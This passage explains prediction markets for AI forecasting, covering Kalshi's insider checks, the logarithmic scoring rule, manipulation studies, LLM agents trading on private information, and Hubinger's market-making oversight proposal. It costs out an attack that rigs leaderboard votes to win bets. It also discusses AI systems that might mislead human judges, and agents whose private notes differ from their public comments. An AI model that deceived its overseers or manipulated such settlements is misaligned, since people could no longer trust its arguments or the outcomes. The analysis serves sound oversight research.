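A contract on an AI release would score badly on at least the first two. Kalshi may refuse to list a market that is both risky and unimportant. In other high-risk markets, it asks traders where they work and tries to block presumed insiders before they trade. But it does not plan to check the answers routinely, according to Quartz (2026), so the question mainly stops people who are honest about their employer.

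Kalshi's surveillance relies heavily on knowing who its traders are. Its head of enforcement told ABC News' *Survival is at stake* (2026) that staff search social media and employment records for links between a bettor and an event, and compare traders' names with lists of paid campaign workers. For the first quarter of 2026, Kalshi reported more than 150 investigations, more than 100 blocked trades, more than 20 referrals to law enforcement and five disciplinary actions. ABC News reported over 200 investigations for the same quarter. The investigations that didn't lead to disciplinary action weren't necessarily false alarms, since cases take time and Kalshi keeps open ones confidential.

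An overseer who reads only the prices cannot see who employs the traders, but could use a score like Kalshi's to decide how much weight to give order flow. Suppose 20% of sudden buying in high-risk markets comes from people who know the answer, compared with 2% in low-risk ones, and the rest is right half the time. If the price was 50 cents before a burst of YES buying, the overseer should raise its forecast to 60% in the high-risk market but only 51% in the low-risk one. These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have tested the method.

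The exchange and the overseer also have conflicting interests when insiders trade. Keeping insiders out protects the exchange's other customers, but it removes the trades that would have made the forecast accurate for the overseer.

### A market maker that follows a formula

A research group or company that runs its own market to forecast AI developments may attract too few traders to support ordinary market makers. It can instead use the logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated market maker that the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 2003. This market maker always quotes a price, and the market's sponsor covers any losses.

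Let y and n be the numbers of YES and NO contracts that traders have bought so far. The rule uses a cost function:

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how much trading it takes to move the price. The price of YES is:

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

With b = 100 and no trades so far, p is 50 cents. Someone who buys 100 YES contracts pays $62.01 and raises the price to 73 cents. If the event happens, the sponsor pays out $100 and loses $37.99. The sponsor's loss grows as traders push the price closer to the right answer, but when the price starts at 50 cents, the loss can never exceed b × ln 2, or about $69 here, even if the forecast moves from complete uncertainty to near certainty.

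A small purchase moves the price by p(1 − p)/b per contract. When b is 100, that is a quarter of a cent at a price of 50 cents and less than a tenth of a cent at 90 cents. The log-odds of the price always equal (y − n)/b, so each YES contract raises them by exactly 1/b, or 0.01 in this example.

A researcher who estimated lambda in this market would get 0.01 whoever was trading. The estimate would fit perfectly but wouldn't measure informed trading, because it would only recover the sponsor's choice of b. Glosten and Milgrom's market maker would choose the same step of 0.01 for one-contract orders if it thought 0.5% of its customers were informed. It would take larger steps if it thought more of them were informed, but the formula would stay the same.

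Traders' profits are more informative. A trader who moves the price from 50 to 73 cents earns b × ln(0.73/0.50), about $38, if the event happens, and loses b × ln(0.50/0.27), about $62, if it doesn't. Each profit or loss measures how much the trade improved or worsened the forecast's logarithmic score. An overseer can add these up for each account at settlement, but needs many independent events to tell skill from luck. Bossaerts and colleagues' test for price-sensitive traders also suits such markets because it is based on how each trader reacts to prices, and Almanis, the site they studied, used this scoring rule.

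### Can a manipulator make a forecast more accurate?

An informed trader and a manipulator can place the same large order for different reasons. The informed trader wants to buy before the price reaches the right level. The manipulator wants the price itself to be high or low, for example to persuade a government that dangerous AI is far away, and may accept a loss to achieve this.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can improve the forecast. They added one to a market like Kyle's. The manipulator wants the price to be as close as possible to a target that the other traders don't know exactly. The other traders adjust for their best guess of the target, so the predictable part of the manipulation doesn't affect the average price. The unpredictable part acts like noise trading. It makes being informed more profitable, which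 encourages more people to find out the truth.

The earlier Kyle example illustrates the last step. When noise orders had a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, an insider expected to earn $5,000. If learning the share's value costs $6,000, and market makers can see whether anyone has paid for it, nobody pays and the price reveals nothing. Adding a manipulator whose unpredictable orders also have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares raises the combined noise to 1,414 shares and the insider's expected profit to $7,071. Paying for the information is then worthwhile, and the price removes half of the uncertainty about the share's value.

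The argument requires someone who can learn the truth and has enough money to trade on it. For a contract on an unannounced AI release, the only people who know may be employees whom the exchange has barred from trading. A rule against insider trading can therefore remove the people who would have corrected a manipulated price.

Field evidence suggests that markets often correct manipulated prices slowly or incompletely. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi placed trades that randomly shifted prices in 817 prediction markets. The effect faded somewhat but was still present 60 days later. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites this result. Markets with more traders and more volume were harder to manipulate.

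One possible reason is that traders gain little by correcting small distortions. The next table shows how much a manipulator loses on average by pushing the price up from a correct 50 cents, under the scoring rule with b = 100. A trader who pushes the price back to 50 cents gains the same amount on average.

| Price after the push | Contracts bought | Manipulator's expected loss and corrector's expected gain |
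|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | 20 | $0.50 |
| 60 cents | 41 | $2.04 |
| 70 cents | 85 | $8.72 |
| 90 cents | 220 | $51.08 |

Doubling the size of a small push roughly quadruples the reward for correcting it. Other traders have a good reason to respond if a manipulator pushes a forecast to 90%, but they gain only 50 cents by correcting a push to 55%. If the sponsor raises b to 10,000, the amounts in the last column grow a hundredfold, but so does the sponsor's maximum loss, to $6,931.

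Rasooly and Rozzi's result shows that an overseer can't assume a wrong price will correct itself within a few weeks, especially in a market with few traders. It doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, because the other traders in their model expect a manipulator and prepare for one.

### Contracts whose outcome traders can change

Hanson and Oprea assume that a manipulator can move the contract's price but not the event it depends on. That assumption fails for some contracts, such as one that pays $1 if bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute interval than at the start. A trader who holds 100,000 of these contracts receives $100,000 if bitcoin finishes one cent up. If bitcoin is almost level in the last few seconds, and buying enough to lift it briefly costs $20,000, the purchase is worthwhile. Traders who correctly expected a fall and bet against the manipulator would then lose, so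 they no longer have an incentive to correct the contract's price.

Contracts that settle on public AI leaderboards have a slower form of this weakness. Blockchain News' *Trump officials meet Anthropic as Polymarket puts it at 91%* reported roughly $15.3 million of trading in a Polymarket contract on which company would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026. A similar contract for the end of the year settles on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where anyone can vote.

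In the simulation described earlier, an attacker needed about 45,000 comparisons to move a model from second place to first if the site had no effective defences. At a hypothetical 10 cents per comparison, the attack would cost $4,500. If contracts on that model cost 20 cents, each would earn 80 cents, so the attacker would need about 5,600 contracts to cover the cost. The attack would be cheaper if the two leading models were nearly tied.

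Leaderboards have two advantages over a five-minute price. Votes accumulate over weeks or months, and the site can delete suspicious ones before settlement. Both make an attack more expensive, though the winnings from a large enough bet could still cover the cost.

Such an attack would also defeat any measure that uses outcomes to identify informed traders. The attacker buys early, the price rises and the contract pays, so the account looks like that of a skilled forecaster or an insider. An overseer would have to examine the votes to find out what happened.

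Kalshi's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* quotes a rule that bars employees and affiliates of a "Source Agency", the organisation whose data settle a contract, from trading on that contract. The rule would cover the leaderboard's staff but not an ordinary visitor who votes. A sponsor who runs its own market can also defend it by keeping b small. At b = 100, an attacker who starts buying at 20 cents can win at most $161, unless other traders keep pushing the price back down and let the attacker buy more.

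AI release contracts have the same weakness, because a company employee who can delay a launch by a day could bet on the delay and then cause it.

### AI agents that trade on private information

In May 2026, the US trading platform Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. If such agents become common in forecasting markets, prices will depend on how well they interpret each other's trades. Galanis tested this in markets where three AI agents took turns trading under Hanson's scoring rule. Each agent received private information, and their combined information always revealed the answer.

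In theory, rational traders in these markets always drive the price to the truth. Trading is worthwhile for them even without noise traders, because the scoring rule's sponsor pays for the information. A wrong final price must therefore come from the agents' reasoning or trading.

The main experiment used eight language models and 1,772 markets at four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a trader had to work out what one other trader knew. The hardest was based on the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people must learn something about themselves from what others do or don't do. At the two easier levels, the median market gave the right answer a probability of almost 100%. This fell to 73% at the third level and 50% at the hardest, where the price was useless.

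Stronger models helped mainly by keeping markets from becoming almost certain of the wrong answer. They had no statistically significant effect on the median market. An agent earned more if its own model was stronger, and less if the models in its group were stronger on average. Telling agents which conditions had helped in earlier markets did not improve the forecasts.

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better at the three easier levels but not at the hardest, where prices now tended to stay near 50% instead of moving close to the wrong answer as before. AI companies have released much stronger models since then, so these results may not describe current agents.

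The experiment also bears on manipulation. Galanis started some markets at 30% or 70% instead of 50%. On average, the starting price made no detectable difference to the final forecast, but it did at the hardest level. The agents could correct a misleading price when they could work out the answer, which fits both Hanson and Oprea's argument and its main condition.

Some agents could also post public comments and leave private notes for their own later turns. In 99% of markets, the agents' comments were much shorter on average than their notes and differed from them in content.

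The agents were more likely to reveal their information in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when some of the markets ended. They did this in nine-round markets too, where revealing information in round 3 or 6 could still reduce their later profits. Galanis concludes that the agents were not planning ahead.

The hardest markets show that a price of 50 cents, which usually suggests that nobody knows the answer, can occur even when the traders collectively have all the necessary information.

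### Market making as a way to oversee AI

Evan Hubinger's *AI Safety via Market Making* (2020) turns the market maker into an oversight method for questions where a person has to judge an AI system that knows more than they do. One model, the market maker, predicts what the person will conclude after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the trader, adds whatever argument would change that prediction the most. The two models repeat these steps until no new argument moves the prediction much, and the person then gives an answer. Training rewards the market maker for predicting that answer and the trader for each change it causes.

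The method should discourage misleading arguments, because the market maker predicts the person's final view. If a later argument would expose a misleading one, a good market maker should expect this and barely change its prediction, so the trader earns little. This protection fails if the person would still be misled after hearing the rebuttal.

Hubinger's trader earns its reward from price impact, which Kyle's insider tries to limit because it makes trading more expensive. The process also ends with a person's opinion rather than settlement against the truth, so it can be no more accurate than a well-informed version of that person.

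*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version. The researchers prompted two copies of the same language model to act as market maker and trader, and used the market maker's last answer in place of the person's. Each run stopped after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 20 percentage points of each other. The table shows how much more often the final answer was right than the first, averaged over the models in each family.

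| Model family | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, five models | +2.7% | +1.2% | +1.0% | +1.8% | −0.3% |
| Qwen3, seven models | +6.1% | +6.1% | +6.7% | +6.0% | +10.0% |
| Llama 3, four models | +5.0% | +1.1% | +0.9% | +0.7% | −0.9% |

Gho and colleagues report a GPT average of −1.0% for justice, but their results for the five models average −0.3%. Medium-sized Qwen models gained most, up to 20% on one test. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, including eight of the ten for OpenAI's two open-weight models. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting point.

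These results are weak evidence for Hubinger's proposal. The comparison with the first answer can't separate the effect of the market from the benefit of thinking for longer. The stopping rule is also loose, since predictions of 42%, 58% and 45% would count as agreement even though they cross 50% twice. Most importantly, Gho and colleagues assumed both models took part in good faith, and they did not test deceptive traders. An overseer would mainly want the method for AI systems that know more than their judge and might mislead it, but the two models here were identical.

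### Markets for information and evidence

Hubinger's method handles questions with yes-or-no answers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend it to other decisions by rewarding an AI system for how much its information improves the choice someone makes. They also address an old problem with selling information. Buyers can't judge information until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, lets a language model inspect the information for the buyer and decide whether to buy it.

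The inspecting model may still lack context, so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let it look at further information about each offer before it decides. The model has to keep what it learns, as their example shows. Suppose someone can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. One seller offers the information that legumes are toxic, and another offers the information that boiling removes the toxins. If the model uses the second fact only to evaluate the first and then discards it, the person will choose rice. If the model keeps both facts, the person can choose boiled legumes, which are the best option.

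Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that a buyer who has not yet seen the offers would prefer this procedure to any other in a broad class. But they call their method for overseeing AI imperfect, and leave open how far the information it produces could fall short of the best possible.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to settle questions that have no official answer, such as which of two AI models is better at a task. Traders can bet, submit evidence or do both. In this example, a piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Once a set number of questions has arrived, the market calculates the share that each model answers correctly, then draws the winner at random, with better odds for the model with the higher share. A setting called the temperature determines how much better those odds are.

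Suppose that model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70. At a temperature of 0.1, A has a 73% chance of winning. A trader who could widen the gap to 20 by replacing ten questions would raise that chance to 88%. At a temperature of 1, the same replacement would raise it only from 52% to 55%, but the result would be close to a coin toss even when one model is clearly better. When setting the temperature, the designer has to balance protection from selective evidence against how well the result reflects the evidence.

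The market uses Hanson's scoring rule with a value of b that falls as good evidence accumulates. If b fell from 100 to 50, each contract would move the price twice as far, and an estimate of lambda would double even if the traders knew no more than before.

Hossain and colleagues proved that traders can gain at most a small amount by hiding evidence or misreporting their beliefs. The proof assumes that traders want to maximise their winnings and can leave evidence out but not invent it. To catch invented evidence, they propose that a language model check each submission and that traders stake money when they dispute its verdict. A company that wanted its model to win for the publicity might still hide unfavourable questions, since the publicity could be worth more than its losses in the market.
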